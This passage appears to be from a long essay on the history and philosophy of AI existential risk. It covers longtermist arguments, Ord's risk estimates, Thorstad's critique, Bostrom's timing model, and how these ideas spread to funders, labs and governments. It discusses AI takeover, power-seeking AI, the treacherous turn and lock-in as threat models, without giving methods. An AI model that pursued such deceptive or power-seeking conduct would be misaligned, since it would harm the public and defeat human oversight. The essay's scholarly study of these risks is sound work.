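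Greaves and MacAskill named "fanaticism" as one of the weakest points in their case. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but you will almost certainly save nobody. They answered that theories which avoid such gambles have strange implications of their own, and that the chances in practice are not so small. On their figures, a society that spent $1 billion on AI safety would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and we take precautions against smaller risks than that when we cycle. But someone who gave $10,000 would have only a 1 in 10 billion chance, and they admitted that the answer is less clear for individuals.

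### From value to duty

The value claim alone does not oblige anyone to act on it. Most people think that parents may spend money on their own children even if it would do more good elsewhere, and that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Greaves and MacAskill therefore gave a separate argument. Their first premise is that one ought to choose an option that is close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and doing so violates no serious moral prohibition. Their second is that the most important decisions today meet these conditions. They concluded that in these decisions we ought to choose an option that is close to the best overall, which, by the value claim, will also be close to the best for the far future.

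The second premise is most plausible when someone has already decided to give money away and is choosing a cause. It is less clear when the question is how much to give, or how much a government should take from present citizens for the sake of future ones. Greaves and MacAskill replied that rich countries are far below the limit of what morality could demand. They also denied that their argument would justify atrocities, partly because there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good.

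One objection to the first premise is that tiny benefits to each of a huge number of people never add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill thought this would also mean that citizens have no duty to vote or cut their carbon emissions, since these acts also make only a tiny difference to each person affected. But they admitted that voting and cutting emissions don't require giving up a chance to save many identifiable lives, as choosing AI safety over bednets may.

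Even if both arguments work, they establish less than the name "strong longtermism" suggests. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish what such arguments support from the much wider claim that far-future effects decide nearly all of our choices. They reach no firm conclusion about whether the wider claim is true.

### The Precipice

Ord wrote *The Precipice* for general readers. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which included extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and an inescapable dystopia. Unlike Bostrom in 2002, he did not sort disasters by whether people become posthuman. He also counted any new kinds of moral beings we might create as part of humanity.

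Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He put the risk from AI that does not share our values at 1 in 10, more than half of the total. He gave 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together.

Good evidence supports the low figure for natural risks. Our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 per cent chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of lasting this long would have been about one in 500 million.

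No such record exists for AI. Ord started with about a 1 in 2 chance that machines will outperform people at almost every task within a century, which he took to be the overall view of experts. His estimate of 1 in 10 for the total risk from AI then implies a 1 in 5 chance that such machines, if they arrive, will destroy our potential. He supported the 1 in 5 with an argument much like Bostrom's, but did not calculate it. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 per cent, about half of Ord's. He asked readers to treat his figures as rough orders of magnitude and argued that even a risk of 1 in 100 would make AI a global priority.

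In a February 2024 talk, published as *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said none of his estimates had moved very far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he saw no clear direction for AI. The leading systems of 2019 were trained to win games and had no information about human values. Language models were trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value, so the problem was now how to make them act on those values. They also did not pursue goals of their own in the way Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's imagined machines do. But the largest technology companies had begun to race one another to develop AI.

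Ord warned that people could probably use language models to build powerful agents, which are systems that take actions to reach a goal. Companies have since done so, which removes some of the reassurance he took from the change.

### Is this the most influential century?

Ord called his book *The Precipice* because he believed we live in an exceptionally dangerous period, which MacAskill doubted. Parfit had written that "We live during the hinge of history", and many longtermists agreed with him. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill (2019) pointed out that one can care about the far future without thinking that our time matters most to it. He accepted longtermism but considered the hinge claim very unlikely, a position he called "outside-view longtermism".

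His main reason was base rates. If humanity lasts for a million years, there will be 10,000 centuries. If we knew nothing else, we should think the chance that ours is the most influential is only 1 in 10,000. To make the claim as likely as not, we would need evidence about 10,000 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. He also argued that people's ability to influence the future has grown with their knowledge, so later generations will probably have more of it. In their paper, he and Greaves imagined longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force because they had no idea how much science would matter.

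MacAskill developed the argument in a paper that became a chapter in a book on Parfit's legacy. According to *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a reader's notes on the paper, he rejected the view that we are passing through a "time of perils" and what he called the Bostrom–Yudkowsky view, which holds that superintelligence will probably arrive this century and that its goals will determine everything that follows. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper says he accepted that such arguments were some evidence that our time is special, but not enough to overcome the low starting probability.

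The disagreement affected whether longtermists should spend their money now or save it. If later generations will have better opportunities, longtermists should save much of their money for them, since a dollar that grows by 5 per cent a year becomes about $17,000 after 200 years. If the crisis is happening now, saving the money would be a serious mistake.

His starting probability is open to challenge because centuries do not all have the same chance of being the most influential. Early centuries have an advantage, since people who live before a possible extinction or permanent takeover can affect everyone who comes after, and later people cannot undo such an event. But medieval people had this advantage too and had no way to use it, so we still need evidence that the decisive events are near.

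### Lock-in and the intelligence explosion

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill emphasized "value lock-in", in which one set of values dominates the world for an extremely long time. He argued that a society's values are partly an accident of history. For example, he thought the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. If a slaveholding empire had conquered the world and then built machines to enforce its laws, slavery might never have ended.

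In Bostrom's main argument, the danger is a machine with goals its makers did not intend, and better alignment would help prevent it. Lock-in could happen even if alignment worked perfectly. Greaves and MacAskill described a dictator who builds superintelligence first, uses it to police his subjects, and gives it his own goals so that it can rule after he dies. MacAskill also thought that if machines replaced us, civilization would continue, so the moral question would be how good their civilization was.

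Three months after the book appeared, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. MacAskill had encouraged its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to make money to give away, and had advised a fund through which FTX supported longtermist projects. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. The collapse removed a major source of money and damaged the reputation of effective altruism and longtermism. It also made people ask whether believing that the stakes are enormous encourages people to break ordinary moral rules. MacAskill condemned the fraud and pointed out that he had argued against such reasoning in print. The collapse does not show that the premises of longtermism are false, but it suggests that a warning against atrocities may do little to restrain someone who has accepted the rest of the argument.

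By 2025 MacAskill was taking an imminent intelligence explosion much more seriously. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, about new weapons, AI-assisted dictatorship, resources in space, and the moral status of digital minds. They could not leave all of these decisions to aligned AI, because some would come up before it existed.

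This brings MacAskill closer to the people he criticized in 2019, but it is not simply a return to the view he had rejected. Bostrom had concentrated on one machine that escapes control, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse worried about many problems arriving faster than institutions could handle them.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad used a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue against the view that high existential risk makes reducing it important. He published a version of the paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* as *High risk, low reward* (2023).

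In the simplest form of the model, humanity has the same chance r of destruction in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is Ord's 1 in 6, the whole future is worth only 5v, or five centuries.

Suppose that we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, so that our chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or fv. Even eliminating this century's risk completely would gain only the value of one century. The gain does not depend on r because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also makes us more likely to be destroyed later.

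High risk weakens the case for longtermism even more if we measure the reduction in percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by one point is worth 0.01 × v/r. That comes to 10v if the risk is 1 in 1,000 per century, but only 0.06v if it is 1 in 6. So the higher people think the risk is in every century, the less reason they have to work on existential risk.

The usual reply, the "time of perils" argument, is that risk will not stay high. Ord expected the dangerous period to last a few centuries at most, because he thought humanity would either learn to control its powers or destroy itself. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in each later one, surviving this century is worth 10,000v, and eliminating this century's risk would gain about 1,700v. This reply depends on the risk falling both soon and very far. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 for ten centuries before it drops,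 the gain falls to about 320v. If it drops after one century but only to 1 in 100, the gain is about 17v.

Thorstad thought it unlikely that we live in such a time. One reason for expecting risk to fall is that people will spread to other planets. That would protect them from asteroids but, according to a *Summary* of his paper, probably not from bioterrorism or misaligned AI, the risks longtermists worry about most. Another reason is that richer societies will spend more on safety, but this argument holds only if safety research reduces risk quickly enough.

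Many people who worry about AI have a third reason, which is that they expect a safe superintelligence to protect us from almost everything else. If so, AI is both the greatest danger and the best hope of making later centuries safe, and making it safe is enormously valuable. But this reply depends on a superintelligence powerful enough to provide that protection, and Thorstad also doubted that machine intelligence would grow so quickly, so his two objections support each other.

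In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad listed other errors that inflate the value of preventing catastrophe. One is neglecting background risk, meaning the other dangers that survivors would still face. This affects the figures in the table above. With a constant risk of 1 in 6 and ten billion lives per century, we should expect only 50 billion future lives, 2,000 times fewer than the restricted estimate. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI, $100 of safety work would then save about 0.05 lives rather than 100. That would still be twice as good as bednets, but the estimate is too rough for a twofold difference to show which is better.

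Ord does not accept a constant risk of 1 in 6, and nobody has to. Thorstad showed that a high estimate of present danger cannot by itself make the case for longtermism. Longtermists also need an argument that the future will be safe, and they have said much less about that. Thorstad concluded that existential risk is one of several competing priorities, not that it is unimportant.

### What people now alive stand to lose

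If AI killed everyone, the roughly eight billion deaths would be a catastrophe on any moral view. Whether this alone justifies giving priority to AI safety depends on how likely it is. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumption of a 0.1 per cent risk, $100 of safety work would save only 0.008 living people, about a third as many as $100 spent on bednets. On Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, it would save 0.8, or 32 times as many as bednets. The two would save the same number at a risk of about 0.3 per cent. These figures assume that the catastrophe would kill everyone and would happen within the lifetimes of people alive today, and they use the same guess about what $1 billion of safety work could achieve.

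Someone who thinks that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing them and their children doesn't need longtermism to be worried. But they would need longtermism, or something like it, to give priority to a one-in-a-million risk, or to think that killing everyone is far worse than killing 99 per cent of people. Longtermism also matters to lock-in, because although a dictatorship is terrible for the people living under it now, the harm from its lasting a million years would fall mainly on people who do not exist yet.

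The choice of whose interests to count makes an even bigger difference to how long we should wait before building superintelligence. In 2003 Bostrom had argued that, for a total utilitarian, a delay of millions of years would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only people who already exist, and got a very different answer. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give them about 1,400. If launching it now carries a probability x of killing everyone, launching increases their life expectancy as long as

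(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

The launch can also be delayed, which gives researchers time to make the machine safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, while one person in forty dies annually. Waiting the first year cuts the risk by 5 points, which adds 70 years to each person's expected life. It also takes away about 17 years, because they might die before the launch. As the risk falls, each further year of waiting adds less expected life and takes away more. The gain and loss are equal when the risk is about 20 per cent, after roughly nine years. In most of the cases Bostrom examined, the best delay was likewise less than ten years, though it was longer if people cared less about distant years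 of their own lives.

Bostrom adopted this perspective for the sake of analysis and left the interests of future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless read the paper as a case for acceleration, a position he called "abhorrent". The 97 per cent figure is the risk below which average life expectancy rises, but a risk that raises the average is not necessarily acceptable. At a risk of 90 per cent, people would be giving up 40 fairly secure years for a one in ten chance of 1,400, and many would refuse even though the average is higher. Bostrom's later models give less weight to very long lives, and he reports that high risks are often still worth taking. But anyone who rejects strong longtermism because it favours small chances of enormous rewards has a similar reason to be wary of this argument.

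## How the ideas reached funders, laboratories and governments, 2012 to 2026

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Within eighteen months, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman had praised it in public, Musk had funded the first large round of grants for AI safety research, Bostrom had spoken at the United Nations, and Musk and Altman had helped found OpenAI. The book did not necessarily cause the rest, since some of these people were already worried about AI when it appeared.

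As before, a person's own account of what changed their mind is better evidence than a citation, and the fact that one event followed another is weaker evidence than either.

### A taxi in Copenhagen

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price, who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who built Skype. As Price recalled in the New York Times in 2013, Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had already written a book about technological disasters. In 2012 the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

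Price, a philosopher, gives a first-hand account of being influenced by Tallinn, a programmer. Tallinn has said that he became concerned in 2009 after reading Yudkowsky's essays online. So the idea reached Price from Yudkowsky through Tallinn, and neither Yudkowsky nor Tallinn held a university post. But the centre also had ties to Bostrom's institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at the institute, later ran the centre.

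The Cambridge centre helped set up a group in the British Parliament for members interested in future generations, and has held more than thirty workshops for academics, officials and companies. These meetings gave researchers access to politicians, but that access isn't evidence that any politician decided differently as a result.

### Three famous readers

Musk was worried about AI before *Superintelligence* was published, so the book cannot have started his concern, though it may have strengthened it. According to a 2023 New York Times history, he became worried in 2012, when Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told him that dangerous machines could follow people to Mars. He warned about AI in a television interview in June 2014. That August, he recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Ough reports that Musk soon became a donor to Bostrom's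 institute, which is better evidence of influence than the tweet, because he paid for more work by the same author.

In January 2015 Gates said that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. He recommended Bostrom's book at a conference in China two months later. His foundation still worked mainly on health and poverty, so Bostrom may have changed Gates's beliefs without much affecting his funding.

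The most informative response came from Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In a February 2015 blog post, he called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject and explained that a machine need not be evil to kill everyone, since most goals could make use of resources that people need. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument, so Altman had absorbed some of the book's reasoning. But Yudkowsky had made similar arguments, and Altman had other advisers. In a second post he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

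### Puerto Rico and the money

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people who worried about superintelligence. The Cambridge centre helped organize the meeting. Afterwards many scientists signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The letter did not mention extinction, so signing it does not show that someone accepted Bostrom's argument. The accompanying list of research priorities is more closely connected to Bostrom, because Daniel Dewey, one of the three people who wrote it, had worked at his institute.

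Musk gave $10 million for such research within days. Jan Leike, then a doctoral student in Australia, wrote in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that the letter led to Musk's gift and that most of the money had gone to 37 projects. Leike wasn't involved in the decision, and Musk had attended the meeting, so the letter may not have been what persuaded Musk. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint research centre with Cambridge.

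The meeting also influenced a much larger funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy. Its leader, Holden Karnofsky, explained in 2016 why he had come to take AI risk seriously. He had assumed that AI researchers had good reasons for being unconcerned. He changed his mind partly because critics of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had no decisive reply and because of what he heard about the Puerto Rico meeting. Both suggested that most researchers had never examined the arguments closely. His account is unusually good evidence of this influence because he had criticized Yudkowsky's institute in print in 2012 and was explaining why he had been wrong.

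Open Philanthropy went on to support Bostrom's institute and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or programmes. It also found about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

The founders of DeepMind hardly needed philosophers to introduce them to superintelligence. Shane Legg, who founded the company in 2010 with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, has said that a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil convinced him that human-level AI was coming. He finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, six years before Bostrom's book appeared. According to the same New York Times history, Yudkowsky helped in a more practical way by introducing Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel,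 who became their first major investor. Hassabis and Legg were attending a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, which Thiel was also funding.

Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was there when OpenAI began, so he is a good witness to that decision. But he was writing seven years later, and he may have enjoyed crediting Yudkowsky with speeding up research that Yudkowsky wanted stopped.

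The documents from 2015 point to rivalry with Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. In May, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk has said that he backed OpenAI because Google co-founder Larry Page didn't take the danger seriously enough. Fear of superintelligence and rivalry with Google were therefore parts of the same motive, since someone who thinks the first superintelligence may take over the world has a strong reason to care who builds it.

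Bostrom had hoped that such fears would make people more careful, but in this case they helped to start a race. OpenAI also planned to share much of its research, and Bostrom warned in a 2016 paper that unrestricted publication might be unwise. In January that year someone sent Musk an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex with the same concern. In the emails that followed, which OpenAI later published, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, agreed that if there was a "hard takeoff", meaning a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe machine. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

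This exchange is strong evidence that an idea had reached the people running a laboratory, because it was private, dated and about an actual decision. They got the idea from a blogger in Yudkowsky's circle who had read Bostrom, so it is hard to divide the credit between Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

Émile P. Torres made a much stronger claim in a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Torres said that all the leading AI companies came directly out of a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and that without these ideologies we almost certainly would not be discussing human-level AI now. The first claim fits DeepMind's early contacts and Anthropic, whose first large funding round Tallinn led. The second is hard to believe because, as Leike points out, the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting already aimed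 at machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Without transhumanism, people might have pursued this goal later or with less talk of extinction, but AI researchers had chosen it before any of these movements existed.

### Stuart Russell's route

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had also been thinking about the question since at least 1995, when the first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig ended by asking what would happen if AI research succeeded. In May 2014, two months before Bostrom's book came out, he warned about superintelligence in a newspaper article with Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek.

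Russell's main argument comes from the mathematics of optimization. If a machine controls ten quantities but its goal depends on only three, it will often push the other seven to extreme values if that helps even slightly with the three. For example, if we tell a machine to get us to the airport as quickly as possible and say nothing about comfort or the law, both will suffer. Russell compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and quotes Wiener on the purpose we put into machines.

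An engineer could reach this conclusion without reading any philosophy. But Russell had contact with the philosophers. He spoke at an Oxford conference on AI in 2013 and recommended Bostrom's book on its cover. He is best described as someone who had his own reasons for concern and then allied himself with people who shared it. His support probably helped Bostrom more than Bostrom's helped him, because AI researchers could not easily dismiss someone who had co-written their textbook.

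### What researchers say drew them in

People often quote Leike as evidence that Bostrom influenced researchers. He wrote in the conclusion to his thesis that concerns about AI had entered the mainstream media through Yudkowsky's "and, more importantly, Bostrom's efforts". He thought *Superintelligence* had given the subject credibility, and he quoted Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk.

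This passage is about the media, and Leike's acknowledgements are more helpful for understanding why he took up the subject himself. He thanked four fellow students for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, and he thanked Yudkowsky's institute for enabling him to run workshops. Both that institute and Bostrom's had paid for some of his travel. Leike gave Bostrom more credit for persuading the public, but Yudkowsky's circle seems to have influenced Leike's own path at least as much as Bostrom did. He later led work on controlling superintelligence at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.

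In 2020, Open Philanthropy tried to study such paths systematically by surveying a selected group of people who were doing longtermist work, including work on AI, or were interested in doing it. Claire Zabel, who led the foundation's grantmaking in this area, was one of the two people behind the survey, according to *Introduction & Takeaways*, the first of seven posts on the results. The two expected the survey to take two hours, but the typical respondent probably spent about three.

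Respondents described how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas. Some named Will MacAskill's work, and about twice as many of them found it through his book *Doing Good Better* as through podcast interviews. Two took Peter Singer's class at Princeton. Others joined a student or local group, most often after attending one of its events. Some started with *Wait But Why*, an illustrated blog whose long post on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil, so Bostrom's ideas reached some people who may not have read his book.

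The respondents gave direct, detailed testimony. But a funder had selected them because they were already involved or interested, so their answers can't show how many others read the same books and lost interest. The question about first exposure also favors whatever people come across most easily. A student might meet effective altruism at a university event and take AI seriously only years later, after reading Bostrom or using a chatbot. Leaders of some of the organizations that the survey asked about, including Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes, also commented on its design. Their comments probably improved the questions, but an independent test of the organizations' influence would not have involved them.

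### Four channels

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the same community as outsiders. Ahmed, who studies technology and society, had noticed a close-knit group with these interests as a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix that the study began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune was about to give the group much more influence. An abstract from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, describes four channels through which the community develops and spreads its ideas.

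The first is community-building through career advice and online forums. A student who wants to do good with her career might ask the charity 80,000 Hours for advice, learn that it regards AI as a leading problem, and find colleagues and job openings on a forum. Ahmed often met people who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. Such a person may take a job in AI safety without being fully convinced by the argument for it.

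Forecasting sites also helped spread the ideas. Their users estimate the year human-level AI will arrive, which turns a speculative question into a number that a journalist or official can quote. The number may summarize informed opinion carefully, but people who choose to forecast AI probably already think the subject is important.

Many AI safety research papers appear first on the community's own forums, where readers can respond within hours. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, AI safety researchers escaped some of the burdens of academia but may also have lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is review by people who don't share the author's assumptions.

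The last channel is prizes. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI. A prize like this rewards criticism, which is to the fund's credit, but it also leads critics to argue in the fund's terms, such as the probability of a catastrophe by a certain year.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, in which the researchers observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. This method suits the study of how a community works, but it is less suited to measuring influence, because watching people discuss an idea does not reveal whether they would have reached it anyway. Other academic fields also have fellowships, prizes and favourite journals, so it would take a comparison to know whether AI safety is unusually closed. Ahmed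 and her colleagues showed that the ideas spread through paid positions and friendships as well as books. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors took money from Bankman-Fried's fund to reduce their teaching and regarded it as an ordinary grant, without asking what the donors believed.

### Philosophers on the payroll

Some philosophers now work inside the laboratories. Amanda Askell, who wrote her doctoral thesis at New York University on ethics in infinite worlds, leads Anthropic's work on the character of its AI system, Claude. In January 2026 the company published Claude's constitution, a long document that describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude and that it uses in training. Anthropic names Askell as the main author and says that Joe Carlsmith, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, wrote significant parts. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith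 wrote a well-known report for Open Philanthropy on whether power-seeking AI systems are an existential risk.

The constitution includes both dangers that Bostrom and MacAskill had described. It counts a world takeover among the worst outcomes, whether by AI systems or by a group of people using AI, and it explicitly includes Anthropic among the possible groups. Carlsmith's earlier report discusses Bostrom's work at length, so Bostrom's influence on him is documented.

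Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who had taught at Oxford, works at Google DeepMind. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argues that because people disagree about morality, we should look for principles they could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true morality and give it to machines. Gabriel was also the lead author of a long DeepMind report in 2024 on the ethics of AI assistants. He had earlier published a critical article about effective altruism, and his approach owes more to John Rawls than to Bostrom, so a laboratory that hires a philosopher has not necessarily adopted the existential risk framing.

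These jobs give philosophers an unusual kind of influence, since what Askell writes affects how a widely used system behaves. But their employers can overrule them, and a philosopher at a company is less free to conclude that the company should stop.

### Who gives the warnings now

In October 2015, Bostrom, by then one of the best-known people warning about AI, spoke alongside Tegmark at a United Nations side event in New York that Georgia's diplomats and a UN research institute had organized. Ough describes this less exactly as briefing a committee. The research institute later opened a centre on AI and robotics, but the timing alone does not show that the event led to it. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* reports that Bostrom's institute advised both the UN and the British Parliament.

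Governments heard these ideas but did little about them. A 2016 White House report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. In 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told the UN General Assembly that humanity was, in Ord's words, "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". But Johnson was talking about climate change, which Ord thought was about a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe.

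Scientists became the main public voices on AI risk in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google that May to speak freely about its dangers. He said he had changed his mind because of what language models could do and because digital minds can share what they learn almost instantly. He did not credit philosophers. Later that month he, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

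By 2026 the heads of the laboratories were giving the most prominent warnings. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators and for companies and countries to coordinate on the speed of progress. Altman agreed that the pace needed controlling. Later that month both men briefed the UN Security Council (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*). Bostrom had spoken at a UN side event eleven years earlier. The executives know far more than he did about the systems in question, but they have a financial interest in how governments respond.

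The US government has also begun using the term "super intelligence". In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". In October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The United States also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it an AI dialogue in its statement.

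People in government now use the word "superintelligence", the title of Bostrom's book, but this is weak evidence that his argument persuaded any of them. Trump used the word while promising never to "stifle" AI, a promise that a reader of the book would hardly expect. In 2025 Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg used the word to advertise a product, promising everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help with their goals.

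As a word spreads, its use also becomes weaker evidence of what a speaker has read. Suppose that in 2012, 80 per cent of people who had read Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" and only 2 per cent of other people did. If you thought there was a 50 per cent chance that someone had read him, hearing her use the word would raise that chance to 98 per cent. If 60 per cent of other people now use it, the chance would rise only to 57 per cent.

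Shared ideas can mislead in the same way. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of machine domination to Wiener's 1960 essay. An official who expresses this fear today might have got it from Bostrom, Wiener, Hinton or a film.

The absence of the vocabulary proves little either. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen people on the community's forums advise one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. If people followed this advice, a policy paper could draw heavily on Ord and MacAskill without using their terms. To detect that influence, a historian would have to know who funded the paper and whom its authors had worked with.

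## Did philosophers originate the ideas or make them respectable?

Philosophers may have discovered the danger from superintelligence, or transhumanists may have discovered it in online discussions and a few philosophers at Oxford made it academically respectable. The table below gives the earliest known statement of ten ideas, the first academic formulation of each, and the people who did most to spread it. The only new name in it is Nick Beckstead, who argued in a 2013 doctoral thesis in philosophy that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important.

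| Idea | Earliest known statement | First academic formulation | Who spread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine pursues the purpose people gave it, not the one they meant | Wiener, 1960 | The same paper | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Russell |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1959 | Good, 1965 (Chalmers added numbered premises in 2010) | Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom |
| Confinement | Drexler, by 1993 | Chalmers, 2010 | Vinge, Yudkowsky |
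| Treacherous turn | Bostrom, 1996, on the Extropians' list | Bostrom, 2012 | Bostrom |
| Instrumental convergence | Clemmensen, 1996, on the Extropians' list | Omohundro, 2008 | Bostrom, Russell |
| Existential risk | Bostrom, 2001 | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, Ord |
| Singleton | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2005 | Bostrom |
| Paperclip example | Yudkowsky, March 2003, on the Extropians' list | Bostrom, July 2003 | Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
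| Orthogonality | Hume, 1739, about reason in general; Bostrom, 2003, about machines | Bostrom, 2012 | Bostrom |
| Longtermism | Sidgwick, 1874 | Beckstead, 2013 | Ord, MacAskill |

Philosophers made the earliest known statement of five of these ten ideas, if Bostrom counts as a philosopher while he was still a doctoral student. They also gave seven of the ten their first academic formulation. But Bostrom made four of those statements and five of those formulations. If he counts as a transhumanist instead, the only first statements philosophers can claim are those of longtermism and, through Hume, the general point behind orthogonality.

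Bostrom was both an academic philosopher and a member of the mailing-list community, and Chalmers, already a famous philosopher of mind, first presented his argument at a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. In their cases, asking what an idea gained when it moved from a mailing list to a journal is more useful than asking which group it came from.

The dates in the table could also change. Journals keep their back issues, but the Extropians' public archive begins only in 1996, so new discoveries are more likely to move the mailing lists' dates earlier than the philosophers'. Some credit may also belong to scientists. The astronomer Carl Sagan was writing about nuclear war at about the same time as Parfit. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, reports his calculation that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity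 survived another ten million years.

### How much of it was transhumanism?

Beard and Torres date the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper and describe three waves of research since then. The first combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism, so the ideal was a future with an enormous number of flourishing posthumans. The second grew out of effective altruism after 2009 and had no built-in commitment to transhumanism. In 2015, for example, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt redefined existential risk as the risk of losing a large fraction of the future's expected value, whatever one values. The third wave brought in people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They hold a wider range of ethical views and study how several problems can combine to cause a collapse.

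Beard and Torres note that many researchers have belonged to more than one wave, and they do not claim that each wave replaced the last. On their account, then, transhumanism explains how the field began but not everything in it. They also describe an older concern about extinction that did not come from transhumanism. It runs from Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), whose hero outlives everyone else, to the physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons after 1945. They wrongly date the founding of Yudkowsky's institute to 2005, three years after Bostrom's paper. The error matters here because he founded it in 2000, two years before the paper.

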